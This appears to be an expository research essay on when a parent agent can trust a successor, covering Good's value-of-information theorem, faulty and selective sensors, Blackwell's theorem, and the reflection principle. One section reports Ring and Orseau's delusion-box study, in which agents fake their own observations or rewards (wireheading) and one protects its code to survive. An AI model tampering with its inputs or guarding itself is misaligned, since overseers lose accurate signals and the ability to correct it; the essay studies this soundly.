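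the sum, over all readings o, of P(o) × (max over a of E(a | o)) ≥ max over a of E(a)

The left side is what the parent expects from a successor that picks the best action after seeing the reading. The right side is the most that the parent can expect from choosing blind. The proof takes four steps:

1. Pick any action a, and suppose that the successor took it whatever the reading. The parent would expect the average of E(a | o) over the readings, weighted by P(o). This average equals E(a), because P(o) × P(s | o) is the probability of o and s together, and adding these up over all the readings gives P(s).
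2. On each reading o, the successor actually takes an action whose expected utility given o is as high as possible. So it takes something worth at least E(a | o).
3. This holds for every reading, so it holds for the average. The successor is worth at least E(a).
4. Since a could have been any action, the successor is worth at least as much as the best blind action.

Step 2 uses only the general fact that the successor chooses the best action given what it sees. The parent never has to work out what that action will be, so the argument satisfies the Vingean principle. Fallenstein and Soares's argument about fallback policies also goes through the readings one at a time, but their parent had to pick a single fallback and could pick a poor one, whereas the comparison here covers every blind action at once.

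The left side is strictly larger unless one action is best for every sensor reading the parent thinks possible. Even if a sensor reveals a lot, it has no value to the parent if it could never change the successor's choice.

The theorem also holds for any list of actions and any payoffs, so a parent that accepts its premises can hand over any decision they apply to, not only a bet on a coin. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deference to an expert in much the same way, as preferring that any decision use the expert's opinions instead of your own.

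### What the coin sensor is worth

With a perfect sensor, the successor acts on "heads" and leaves things alone on "tails". The parent expects

½ × $50 + ½ × $20 = $35

This is $5 more than the $30 from acting without the sensor. The sensor makes a difference only when the coin lands tails, when it lets the successor take $20 instead of $10. That adds $10 half of the time, or $5 on average. This $5 is the *value of information*, the expected gain from choosing after the observation instead of before it.

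The value changes with the parent's credence in heads. Suppose the parent suspects that the coin is biased:

| Credence in heads | Best blind choice | With a perfect sensor | Value of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 (leave alone) | $20 | $0 |
| 0.1 | $20 (leave alone) | $23 | $3 |
| 0.25 | $20 (either) | $27.50 | $7.50 |
| 0.5 | $30 (act) | $35 | $5 |
| 0.9 | $46 (act) | $47 | $1 |
| 1 | $50 (act) | $50 | $0 |

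The sensor is worth most when the parent's credence in heads is 0.25, where its two blind options look equally good. It is worth nothing to a parent that is already certain. As the credence in heads rises from 0 to 1, the value of the best blind choice stays at $20 until 0.25 and then climbs to $50. With a perfect sensor, the value rises in a straight line from $20 to $50. It is never lower than the value of the blind choice, because the blind line has the same endpoints and bends upwards.

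The theorem applies even if the reading leaves some uncertainty. In Schurz's example, someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a trip. The chance of rain is 20%. An umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and going without is worth 0 either way. Taking the umbrella is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the traveller should leave it at home. A falling barometer raises the chance of rain to 95%, which makes the umbrella worth 2.8. If the barometer doesn't fall, the chance is 15% and the umbrella is worth −0.4.

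These figures imply that the barometer falls on one day in sixteen. A traveller who takes the umbrella only on those days can expect 1/16 × 2.8 = 0.175, which is better than 0. On one in twenty of those days it stays dry, and the traveller carries the umbrella needlessly. As Ahmed and Salow stress, the theorem is about what the agent expects beforehand and doesn't guarantee that looking will turn out well.

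### Ramsey, Hosiasson and Savage

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, proved this before Good did, in two manuscript pages on "the value of knowledge" that Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Ramsey drew a graph like the one the table above gives for the coin and argued that the line for the uninformed choice must curve upwards. He then considered evidence that, like the barometer, only moves the probability of a proposition up or down, and found that the gain is positive unless the evidence is irrelevant.

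The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. She had visited Cambridge and read some of Ramsey's unpublished work. According to Torsell, she compared two versions of a gambler who makes a series of bets and found that the one with more information about the events has total expected gains at least as large as the other's. L. J. Savage proved a version of the theorem in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989) credits the result to Savage and Good together.

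Good's note also dealt with a gap between his theorem and Ayer's question. The theorem is about whether to gather *new* evidence, while Carnap's principle is about using evidence the agent already has. Good replied that an agent can treat its existing evidence as a record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. If consulting it costs almost nothing, the theorem applies. The parent therefore has a reason of its own to want its successor to use all the evidence it has. A successor could average $15 if its verifier never consults the suggester's reading, but it averages $35 if its verifier has the reading and chooses the best action.

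### More sensors and later generations

The theorem also helps a parent choose between successors. Suppose one design has a coin sensor and another has the same sensor plus a thermometer. The parent can apply the theorem again after each possible coin reading, starting from its credences given that reading. Whatever the coin reading, adding the thermometer can't lower expected utility, so the parent should expect the design with both sensors to do at least as well. The parent can't use this argument to compare a design that has only the coin sensor with one that has only the thermometer. To make that comparison, it has to know which decisions the successor will face.

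Once a successor has taken its reading, it is in the same position its parent was in. It has credences and a goal, and it can build an agent that will see still more. The same four steps apply, so each generation can approve the next, and no agent needs a stronger theory than its successor uses. Demski and colleagues note that Stuart Armstrong had already pointed out that the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he didn't use this to prove that such agents tile.

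The probabilistic argument is easier partly because step 2 assumes that the successor will find the best action and take it. The logical agents had to prove a comparable fact about their successors' reasoning, and Löb's theorem prevented them from doing so. Good's theorem accounts for the successor's extra observations, but the parent needs other grounds for trusting the successor's calculations.

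### What each premise rules out

Skyrms points out that Good's proof requires an agent that reasons well and is also *certain* that it will update correctly and choose the best action. A parent must likewise be certain that its successor will do both.

The successor must share the parent's prior beliefs. Suppose the umbrella's owner sends a successor that agrees with him about how often the barometer falls on wet days and on dry days, but starts out 80% sure of rain instead of 20%. Even when the barometer doesn't fall, the successor is still about 74% sure of rain, so it takes the umbrella on every trip. By the owner's lights, that is worth −0.2. He would do better to leave the umbrella at home and never look at a barometer.

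The successor must also have the parent's utilities and act on them. Skyrms's counterexample is a "compulsive loser", who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst available action. In the coin example, he would do nothing on heads and act on tails, for an average of $15. A successor with the opposite goal would do the same.

Next, the successor must conditionalize on what it observes. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever he observes. A successor that did this would be certain of tails whenever the coin landed heads, and it too would average $15. The proof as it stands doesn't cover successors that depart from conditionalization in less extreme ways.

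The possible readings must also form a *partition*, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and the parent must know the set in advance. Ahmed and Salow argue that ordinary perception does not always meet these conditions. Their example, adapted from Timothy Williamson, is a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position, so if the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

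She can buy a bet that pays $1 if the hand is at an even position, or one that pays $1 if it is at an odd position. Each costs 60¢. Before looking, she thinks each bet is worth 50¢, so she buys neither. Suppose she looks and the hand is at 53. Two of the three positions she can't rule out are even, so if she thinks all three equally likely, the even bet now seems worth about 67¢. She buys it and loses. If the hand is at an even position, she buys the odd bet and loses that instead. So looking is certain to cost her 60¢, and she can work this out in advance.

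Step 1 of the proof fails in this case because the things she might learn overlap. For example, "52, 53 or 54" and "53, 54 or 55" are both true when the hand is at 53. There are 60 such possibilities, each with probability 3/60, so their probabilities add up to 3 instead of 1. Averaging over them no longer gives the original value of an action.

She could avoid the loss by conditionalizing on the fact that she learned "52, 53 or 54", since she would learn exactly that only if the hand were at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that a glance can give her this evidence without telling her exactly what evidence she has, though they admit that this is debatable. The loss also depends on her treating the three positions as equally likely. If she were 80% confident of the middle one, she would buy the winning bet. A parent can avoid the problem by giving the successor a sensor that stores each reading as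 a distinct number, which the successor can look up and conditionalize on.

However, the evidence doesn't have to make any proposition about the world certain. Graves proved the theorem for agents whose evidence only makes a proposition more or less likely. Skyrms showed that even less is enough, provided the parent's present credences fit with those it expects the successor to have.

Observation must also be free, meaning that the agent gives up nothing for it, including time and other opportunities. The coin sensor is worth $5, so a parent that has to pay $6 for it should act without it. It can be easy to miss what an agent loses by waiting. Skyrms describes an agent that can always get more free information and can put off its decision for any finite time. If it accepts every offer, it never decides. Each delay looks justified, much as it did for the agent in the procrastination paradox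 that never pressed its button. But the theorem doesn't cover an agent that never chooses, because it compares choosing now with observing and *then choosing*.

The successor must still have every option the parent had. If the chance to act on the coin expires before the reading arrives, the successor can only leave things alone, which is worth $20, so the parent should act without the reading, which is worth $30. Extra options do no harm, because the successor takes them only when they better serve the goal it shares with the parent.

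Finally, the payoffs must not depend on whether anyone observes. Schurz similarly requires that the evidence change only the probabilities, not the utilities. The premise fails if other people react to the successor's looking, or if the test uses up the thing it is testing. Skyrms illustrates the second case with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry until they need it, lights it beforehand to check that it is dry.

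## What if the sensor is wrong or reports selectively?

The barometer in the umbrella example sometimes falls on dry days. The traveller still gains by looking at it, because he knows how often this happens. Good's theorem allows for errors of this kind, so a parent can do well with an inaccurate sensor, but it needs the right model of the sensor and a successor that uses the same model.

### How accurate the coin sensor has to be

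Suppose the coin sensor shows the correct side with probability q, whichever way the coin landed, and q is at least 1/2. The successor follows the reading, so it acts on "heads" and leaves things alone on "tails". Four things can happen:

| Coin | Reading | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | "Heads" | q/2 | $50 |
| Heads | "Tails" | (1 − q)/2 | $20 |
| Tails | "Tails" | q/2 | $20 |
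| Tails | "Heads" | (1 − q)/2 | $10 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives an expected payoff of $15 + $20q. That is $35 with a perfect sensor and $33 with one that is right 90% of the time. At 75% accuracy it is $30, which the parent could get without the sensor, so following the reading earns more only if the sensor is right more than 75% of the time.

A sensor below this threshold still carries some information. If q is 0.6, a reading of "tails" lowers the credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.4. But acting is still worth 0.4 × $50 + 0.6 × $10 = $26, which is more than $20. A successor that reasons well therefore acts whatever the reading, and earns $30 on average, the same as it would with no sensor. The sensor does harm only if the successor follows its readings anyway.

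A sensor that the parent knows to be wrong 90% of the time is worth as much as one that is right 90% of the time. The successor treats "tails" as evidence of heads and earns $33. If it took the same readings literally, it would earn $15 + $20 × 0.1 = $17. A sensor that is right half of the time is the least informative.

Now suppose the parent doesn't know whether the installer crossed the wires, and thinks the sensor is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time. Its credence that the next reading will be correct is 0.5, so the sensor is useless for now, although either version would be worth $33 to a parent that knew which one it had. The successor can learn more by testing the sensor on a coin it can see. If the sensor reads that coin correctly, the credence that the wires are straight rises to 0.9. The credence that the next reading will be correct rises to 0.9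 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and following the sensor becomes worth $31.40. If the sensor misreads the coin, doing the opposite of what it reports is worth the same amount.

The successor can run this test itself, but only if its sensor model allows for crossed wires. Conditionalization can't raise a credence of zero, so a successor that starts out certain that the wires are straight will attribute every failed test to chance.

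### When the successor has a different sensor model

Suppose the parent thinks the sensor is right 60% of the time, but the successor's program assumes 95%. After a reading of "tails", the successor has a credence of 0.05 in heads, calculates that acting is worth $12, and leaves things alone. It therefore follows the sensor and expects to earn $34 on average. The parent expects it to earn $15 + $20 × 0.6 = $27, which is less than the $30 from acting blind, so the parent shouldn't build it.

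This successor has the same goals as its parent, agrees that the coin is fair, and conditionalizes correctly. The two disagree only about how often the sensor is right. If the parent is the one who is mistaken, it has turned down a successor worth $34.

The opposite disagreement costs less. If the parent thinks the accuracy is 0.95 and the successor assumes 0.6, the successor ignores the sensor and earns $30, which is $4 less than the parent could have had but no worse than having no sensor.

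On any question with two possible answers, a successor that trusts its sensor too little still does at least as well in expectation as the blind choice, as long as it moves its credence in the right direction. This is because the gap in expected utility between two actions changes linearly with the credence in either answer. If an action already looks better than the blind choice when the successor has moved its credence only part of the way, moving the rest of the way can only increase that action's lead. An overconfident successor moves its credence too far and may switch to a worse action. So a designer who can't program the sensor's exact accuracy should err towards 0.5.

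Some disagreements about the sensor's accuracy don't affect a given decision. If the parent thinks the accuracy is 0.8 and the successor assumes 0.95, both would follow the sensor, and the parent expects $31. But suppose somebody offers the successor a ticket that costs 90¢ and pays $1 if the reading was correct. The successor buys it, and the parent expects to lose 10¢ on it. A parent that can't foresee which decisions will come up therefore has a reason to want the successor's sensor model to match its own.

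### Which sensor is better for every decision

The same ignorance makes it hard to choose between sensors. The parent can calculate what each sensor is worth for a known decision, but for unknown decisions it would need to show that one sensor is at least as good as the other whatever the payoffs are. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when this is possible.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) calls a sensor an *experiment*, which specifies the probability of each reading in each state of the world. He takes a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows any combination of expected losses that the other allows. He compares this with a condition that doesn't mention decisions, which holds when someone could produce the second sensor's readings by adding noise to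 the first's, where the noise doesn't depend on the state of the world. Economists call this *garbling*.

If we randomly flip the reading of the coin sensor with an accuracy of 0.9 one time in four, the result is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. So a sensor with an accuracy of 0.7 is a garbled version of one with an accuracy of 0.9. Kosenko (2021) writes this in matrix form as B = ΓA, where A and B are the probability tables for the original and garbled sensors and Γ is the table for the noise.

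*Blackwell's theorem* states that the two conditions are equivalent. One direction is easy to prove, because a successor with the better sensor can add the noise itself and then act as it would have with the worse one. It can therefore do at least as well on any decision, and it may do better by leaving out the noise.

The other direction is harder to prove. If no amount of noise turns the first sensor into the second, then the second is better for some decision. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for worlds with two possible states and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with a proof for sensors with finitely many readings and gave a new proof without that restriction.

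Good's theorem about free information is a special case of Blackwell's theorem, by which a sensor is at least as good as any garbled version of it. A broken sensor that always shows "heads" is a garbled version of every sensor, since anyone can ignore a reading and write down "heads". So every sensor is at least as good as the broken one. The backwards sensor is as good as the accurate one for the same reason, since swapping every reading turns either into the other. This assumes that the successor knows which of the two it has.

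Many pairs of sensors have no overall winner. Suppose Sensor H always shows "heads" when the coin landed heads, but also shows "heads" on half of the tails. Its "tails" readings are conclusive and its "heads" readings aren't. Sensor T is the reverse: it always shows "tails" when the coin landed tails, but also on half of the heads. Here is what each is worth to a successor that uses it well, if leaving things alone pays the usual $20 and if it pays $40:

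| Leaving alone pays | No sensor | Sensor H | Sensor T |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $30 | $32.50 | $30 |
| $40 | $40 | $40 | $42.50 |

When leaving things alone pays $20, the successor will act unless it has strong evidence of tails, which only Sensor H can provide. When leaving things alone pays $40, the successor will act only if it has strong evidence of heads, which only Sensor T can provide.

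Sensor T shows "heads" for half of the coins that land heads and for none that land tails. Sensor H shows "heads" for every coin that lands heads and for half of those that land tails. Adding noise to Sensor H can't reproduce Sensor T. To match T when the coin lands heads, the noise would have to leave some of H's "heads" readings unchanged, but then the noisy sensor would also sometimes show "heads" for a coin that landed tails, which T never does. The parent can't choose between H and T without some idea of the payoffs.

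Blackwell shows that if one sensor is better than another, it stays better when an engineer adds the same third sensor to both designs, provided that the third sensor's errors are independent of theirs. The engineer can therefore upgrade the sensors in a thirty-sensor machine one at a time. Errors are not always independent, though, since two thermometers on the same faulty power supply will tend to fail together.

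### True reports that lose money

A sensor can mislead a successor without showing anything false. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021; first circulated in 1989) gives an example with three possible worlds, a, b and c. In world a, the sensor rules out only c; in world c, it rules out only a; and in world b, it rules out both a and c.

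Suppose the three worlds are equally likely, and somebody offers the successor a bet that wins $3 in world b and loses $2 in the others. The successor takes each report *at face value*, meaning it discards the worlds the report rules out and treats the rest as still equally likely.

| World | Report | What the bet seems to be worth | What the bet pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | "Not c" | ½ × $3 − ½ × $2 = $0.50 | −$2 |
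| b | "Neither a nor c" | $3 | $3 |
| c | "Not a" | ½ × $3 − ½ × $2 = $0.50 | −$2 |

The bet looks good in all three worlds, so the successor always accepts it and loses a third of a dollar on average. Without a sensor, it would have calculated this loss and turned the bet down. In Geanakoplos's version, world b has probability 3/7, the other worlds have 2/7 each, and the stakes are 1, so the successor loses 1/7 on average.

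The successor could avoid the loss by asking why it got the report it did. In world b, the sensor rules out both a and c, so a report of only "not c" means the world is a, and a report of only "not a" means it is c. A successor that works this out accepts the bet only in world b and makes $1 on average with the same sensor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require that a logical successor's sensors add only true sentences, and this sensor meets that requirement. Such a successor would be safe here, because in worlds a and c it couldn't prove that the bet wins, so it wouldn't bet. A successor that reasons with probabilities needs more than true reports, because it also acts on what a report makes likely.

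How likely a report makes something depends on what the sensor would have shown in other worlds. Three different sensors could all produce the report "not c" in world a:

| Sensor | When "not c" appears | Credence in b | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches only for c | Always in a, always in b | 1/2 | $0.50 |
| In b, shows "not a" or "not c" at random | Always in a, half the time in b | 1/3 | −$0.33 |
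| Geanakoplos's sensor | Always in a, never in b | 0 | −$2 |

Taking "not c" at face value is correct if the sensor checks only for c. With either of the other two sensors, doing so means using the wrong sensor model, as the successor that assumed an accuracy of 0.95 did. The successor's total evidence includes the fact that it got this particular report, and here taking that fact into account makes the difference between winning and losing.

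The successor itself can report selectively, as can its sensors. Geanakoplos lists several ways people process information badly, including forgetting things, ignoring unpleasant news, and failing to notice when nothing happens. He takes his motto from the Sherlock Holmes story in which the important clue is that a dog did nothing in the night.

### When taking reports at face value is safe

A parent might not trust its successor to work out why each report appeared. Geanakoplos asks when a successor that doesn't do this will still never be worse off for having information. He finds three conditions, all about which worlds the successor considers possible after each report.

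The successor must be *nondeluded*, meaning it never rules out the actual world. A successor that treats a 0.6-accurate coin sensor as infallible violates this condition. It follows every reading and earns $27, when it could have earned $30 by ignoring the sensor.

Another condition, which Geanakoplos calls *knowing that you know*, is that whatever the successor has ruled out, it would also have ruled out in every world it still considers possible. Suppose a sensor rules out world a when the world is b, and shows nothing in worlds a and c. A bet wins $3 in world c and loses $2 in the others. In world b, the successor rules out a, treats b and c as equally likely, and accepts the bet. It should have ruled out c too, because the sensor would have shown nothing there. In worlds a and c, the successor has no report and declines. It therefore bets only in world b, where it loses $2, for an average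 loss of 67¢ across the three worlds.

The sets of worlds must also be *nested*, meaning that for any two of them, either they share no worlds or one contains the other. The sensor with the misleading true reports satisfies the other two conditions but breaks this one, because "a or b" and "b or c" share b and neither contains the other.

Geanakoplos proves that if all three conditions hold, a successor that takes its reports at face value expects to do at least as well in any decision as it would with less information. If any condition fails, the successor would do better with less information for some probabilities and payoffs.

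Good's proof required the possible readings to form a partition. Every partition meets Geanakoplos's conditions, but so do some sensors whose readings don't form one. He imagines scientists who would notice gamma rays if the ozone layer were decaying, but who wouldn't notice the absence of gamma rays if it weren't. When there are no gamma rays, the scientists remain in doubt, although they could have worked out that the ozone layer is fine. Even so, no decision goes worse for them than it would without a detector.

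Reports that leave out bad news are more dangerous. Suppose a factory runs two safety tests, each equally likely to pass or fail, and a branch office forwards only the passes to the successor. Launching the product earns $3 if both tests passed and loses $2 otherwise. If the successor hears of one pass and doesn't know that the office withholds failures, it treats the other test as a fair coin toss and launches, expecting to gain 50¢ on average. It also launches if it hears of two passes, but not if it hears of none. Over the four equally likely results, it gains $3 once, loses $2 twice and gets nothing once, for an average loss of 25¢. If it knew that the office never forwards failures, it would launch only after hearing of two passes, for an average gain of 75¢.

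Geanakoplos shows that nesting amounts to remembering things in a fixed order. A nested agent may stop early, but if it remembers one item, it remembers every item before it. In his example, the agent remembers both results when they are the same, only the first after a pass and then a failure, and nothing after a failure and then a pass. If the factory's reports followed this rule, the successor would launch after two passes, or after a pass and then a failure. Across the four possible pairs of results, it would gain $3 once and lose $2 once, an average gain of 25¢. That is less than the 75¢ it would make if it understood the rule, but more than the nothing it would make without reports.

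In *Evidence*, Dorst (2016) suggests that good inquiry has a similar structure. An investigator settles easy questions first, and each answer leads to harder questions until she reaches some she can't answer. He applies this to the unmarked clock, where a glance at the hand seemed to guarantee a losing bet. On his account, the observer first makes a best guess about where the hand is, then settles how far off that guess might be. Her final beliefs no longer depend only on where the hand is, so an odd position no longer guarantees that she will lean towards even.

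### Sensors that the successor can change

In all of these examples, the successor reads the sensor without affecting it, but real machines often affect their own sensors. If a robot controls a heater and its thermometer sits next to the heater, switching on the heat raises the reading before it warms the room. The sensor model then has to give the probability of each reading for each combination of world state and action. If the successor's model leaves out the heater's effect on the thermometer, the successor will conclude that the room is warm and switch the heat off too soon.

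In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau study an extreme case. All of an agent's observations of the world pass through a *delusion box*, which the agent can program to replace any observation with another. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The agent learns from experience that the box probably exists, and Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would then use it.

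A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximize a reward signal that arrives with its observations, so it would set the box to deliver the maximum reward forever. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent expects an average reward of r without the box. Ring and Orseau show that it will use the box by the time its credence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, this bound is 2/3.

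A goal-seeking agent, as they define it, counts its goal as achieved when it receives a certain series of observations, and it prefers to receive them sooner. It will use the box once it is confident enough that faking those observations takes fewer steps than earning them. If faking takes two steps and earning takes five, a credence of 1/8 is enough. A third agent, which tries to predict its own observations, would use the box to make them predictable.

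Ring and Orseau's fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, avoids constant use of the box. It learns most from observations it can't predict, and it already knows what its own program will produce. An observation the agent has written for itself can't rule out any hypothesis about the world beyond the box.

In Blackwell's terms, the box garbles the original reading by passing it through a program that the agent chose before seeing that reading. The entry *delusion box* on the discussion site LessWrong likewise describes the agent as sabotaging its own source of information. For any decision about the outside world, the box's output is at best as useful as the original readings. In the coin example, a successor that wants dollars as much as its parent does would give up $5 by fixing the display at "heads", because it would then have to choose without any information about the coin.

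The box breaks the assumption that the sensor is reliable. The parent expected $35 because its sensor model tied each reading to the coin, but the readings now depend on what the successor did to the sensor. The name "delusion" is slightly misleading, since the successor can update its beliefs correctly throughout. It remembers programming the box and need not believe that the coin landed heads. The reinforcement-learning agent can even alter only the reward and leave its other observations intact.

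The three agents that use the box willingly also have goals that concern only what they observe. A parent that cares about the world and builds one of them has already failed to pass on its own goal. Requiring proofs doesn't solve this problem. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would use the box too. If the machine's utility depends only on its inputs, using the box does increase its utility, and a proof of this would be valid.

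They also consider worlds that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box has the same best strategy as an agent that wants only to survive. The box supplies full reward as long as the agent's code remains intact, so the agent only has to protect its code. If a parent built this agent to earn money from a coin, the agent would protect itself and ignore the coin.

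One proposed remedy is to have the agent calculate utility from its model of the world instead of its raw observations. Such an agent has no reason to fake a reading, because its model will show that doing so doesn't improve the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach ("wireheading" means tampering with one's own reward). It accepts that the approach requires an accurate model of the environment, but argues that agents with inaccurate models have simpler ways to fail, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

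## When should the parent defer to beliefs it cannot check?

A parent with a good sensor model can calculate what its successor should believe after each reading. But it usually won't see the readings, and it may not be able to follow the successor's reasoning. Sometimes it can learn only the successor's conclusion, for example that its credence in heads is now 0.9. A parent that adjusts its own beliefs to fit this conclusion *defers* to the successor. Philosophers have mostly studied deference to experts and to one's own future self, but their rules also apply to a parent and a successor.

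### The reflection principle

Bas van Fraassen proposed the best-known rule in 1984. Write P for the parent's credences and Q for the successor's, whatever they turn out to be. The *reflection principle* is

P(A | Q(A) = r) = r

If the parent supposes that the successor's credence in A will be r, then on that supposition its own credence in A should also be r. The parent's present credence should therefore be the average of the credences it thinks the successor might have, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of someone who is certain that tomorrow she will be either 60% or 70% confident of rain on Saturday, and thinks these equally likely. She should be 65% confident today.

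A parent can derive the principle if it is certain that the successor will start from the parent's own prior and conditionalize on true evidence. Suppose the successor has two coin sensors, each right 75% of the time, with independent errors:

| Readings | Probability | Successor's credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| "Heads", "heads" | 0.3125 | 0.9 |
| "Heads", "tails" | 0.1875 | 0.5 |
| "Tails", "heads" | 0.1875 | 0.5 |
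| "Tails", "tails" | 0.3125 | 0.1 |

The derivation takes three steps:

1. After readings o, the successor's credence in A is P(A | o), because it has conditionalized the parent's prior on o.
2. So the successor's credence in A is r exactly when P(A | o) = r. In the table, a credence of 0.5 means that the sensors disagreed, though it doesn't reveal which of them showed "heads".
3. If the parent learns only that the successor's credence is r, it learns that one of those readings occurred. Its own conditional credence in A is r on each of them, so it is r on average.

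The parent can therefore adopt the successor's credence without knowing which readings produced it. The four credences in the table also average 0.5, the parent's current credence.

### A betting argument

Van Fraassen's more ambitious argument for the principle claims that anyone who violates it is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that look fair when the agent accepts them but together guarantee a loss. Briggs (2009) sets out the bets in detail in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*.

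Suppose the parent thinks that the successor's credence in heads is equally likely to end up at 0.9 or 0.1. It also thinks that if the credence is 0.9, the coin is only 70% likely to have landed heads. A bookmaker can then offer three bets:

1. The parent sells a ticket that pays $1 on heads, for 70¢. The sale goes ahead only if the successor's credence turns out to be 0.9.
2. The parent wins 10¢ if the successor's credence turns out to be 0.9 and loses 10¢ if it doesn't.
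3. If the successor's credence is 0.9, the successor buys the ticket back for 90¢.

Each agent's bets are fair by its own credences, but the pair lose 10¢ overall however the coin landed. If the successor's credence is 0.9, they lose 20¢ on the ticket and win 10¢ on the second bet. If it is 0.1, their only loss is 10¢ on the second bet.

But the parent could have a good reason for its 70%. Perhaps the sensor is right 70% of the time and the successor's program assumes 90%. The parent's credence is correct given what it knows, and the bookmaker profits because the successor will pay 90¢ for a ticket worth 70¢. Raising the parent's credence to 90% would make the parent overconfident too. The parent would do better not to build the successor, or not to let it bet.

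### Drugs and forgetting

Two counterexamples from 1991 support the same point about people. In one, David Christensen imagines a drug called LSQ that makes anyone who takes it 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you are about to take LSQ, the reflection principle requires you to be 99% confident now that you will be able to fly. That is plainly wrong, because taking the drug is no evidence that you can fly.

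In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti for dinner. You will later forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti on 10% of evenings, so your credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.1. By the principle, you should already doubt that you are eating spaghetti, even with the plate in front of you.

Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of the examples his critics had raised to the story of Ulysses, who knew he would lose his judgment when he heard the sirens. He replied with a more general version of the principle and an argument that didn't rely on Dutch books.

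Christensen concluded that if a bookmaker can exploit the difference between your beliefs today and your beliefs next year, this shows only that they differ, as two people's beliefs often do. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because an agent that makes plans needs its earlier and later beliefs to fit together better than two strangers' beliefs do. A parent and successor need this too, even if they are separate machines, because the parent builds the successor to carry out a plan.

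Briggs instead distinguishes *incoherence* from *self-doubt*. An agent is incoherent if it doesn't conditionalize, and self-doubting if it merely suspects that it is or will be incoherent. Either kind of agent can be Dutch-booked, but self-doubt may be reasonable, for instance if somebody is about to force the drug LSQ on you. In the betting example, the parent's doubts are about its successor, and they are well founded.

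### Allowing for the successor's mistakes

Briggs's *qualified reflection* limits van Fraassen's rule to agents that are certain of two things. In this case, the parent must be certain that the successor will conditionalize on any evidence as the parent would, and that it will become certain of a piece of evidence only if that evidence is true. If the possible pieces of evidence also form a partition and the parent knows its own credences, the rule follows from the axioms of probability, much as in the derivation above.

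The counterexamples don't meet these conditions. LSQ might make you draw a conclusion that your evidence doesn't support, which violates the first condition, or make you hallucinate evidence that would support it, which violates the second. Forgetting violates the first, because conditionalizing can't lower a credence from certainty to 0.1.

One case that other philosophers offered as a counterexample meets the conditions. A scientist at a small university believes she has made an important discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that she should lower her credence now, instead of waiting for the contrary evidence, if she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading and expects to respond to it properly. Similarly, if a parent is sure that a well-built successor will come to reject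 one of the parent's beliefs, the parent already has a reason to doubt that belief.

Few agents can be certain that a later agent will make no mistakes, so Briggs also gives a formula that allows for errors:

P(A | Q(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which the parent expects r to exceed the credence that the successor's evidence supports. Briggs illustrates this with Patrick Maher's example of a magician named Persi. You are 90% sure that Persi knows how a coin landed, and you know that you will fully believe his report either way. If he reports heads, the probability of heads is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but your credence will be 1, so D is 0.05. For the overconfident successor in the betting example, D is 0.2. For LSQ, D is the whole difference between 0.99 and your present credence, so you learn nothing from the fact that you will believe you can fly.

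The formula lets a parent correct the successor's credence, as one would correct the reading of a gauge known to run high. But this only helps if the parent is the one who acts. After Persi has spoken, you would pay 99¢ for a ticket that you now know would be worth 95¢. A successor likewise acts on its own credences, not the parent's corrected version of them, so a parent that knows exactly how to correct its successor's errors may still have a reason not to build it.

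Reflection removes this gap. If the parent satisfies the principle for the successor's credences as a whole, then when it supposes that the successor has particular credences, it shares them under that supposition and agrees about which action is best. Good's argument for free information then works with the successor's credences in place of the readings. Dorst and colleagues note that, conversely, if the successor is certain of its own credences, the parent prefers to hand over every possible decision only if the parent satisfies reflection. They also show that if the parent would rather not hand over even one decision, a bookmaker can design one choice for the parent and one for the successor, each with an option not to bet, that together guarantee a loss.

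### More information and better judgment

A successor's rationality isn't enough to justify deferring to it, as a case from Pettigrew shows. Suppose complicated evidence about a stock-market crash permits any credence between 0.44 and 0.47. Your credence is 0.45, and you know it will drift to 0.46 over the next two hours without any new evidence. Both credences are rational, but you have no reason to move to 0.46 now, because your later self won't know anything you don't.

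In 2004, the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two kinds of expert. People defer to a *database expert* because she has more information, and to an *analyst expert* because she is better at judging what information supports. For example, a junior doctor who has read a patient's file is a database expert for a colleague who hasn't seen it. A senior specialist who hasn't read the file may be an analyst expert for both of them.

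These experts call for different kinds of deference. The colleague can adopt the junior doctor's credence, since it already takes the file into account. The junior doctor has facts that the specialist is missing, so she should adopt the credence the specialist would have after hearing them, not the specialist's present credence.

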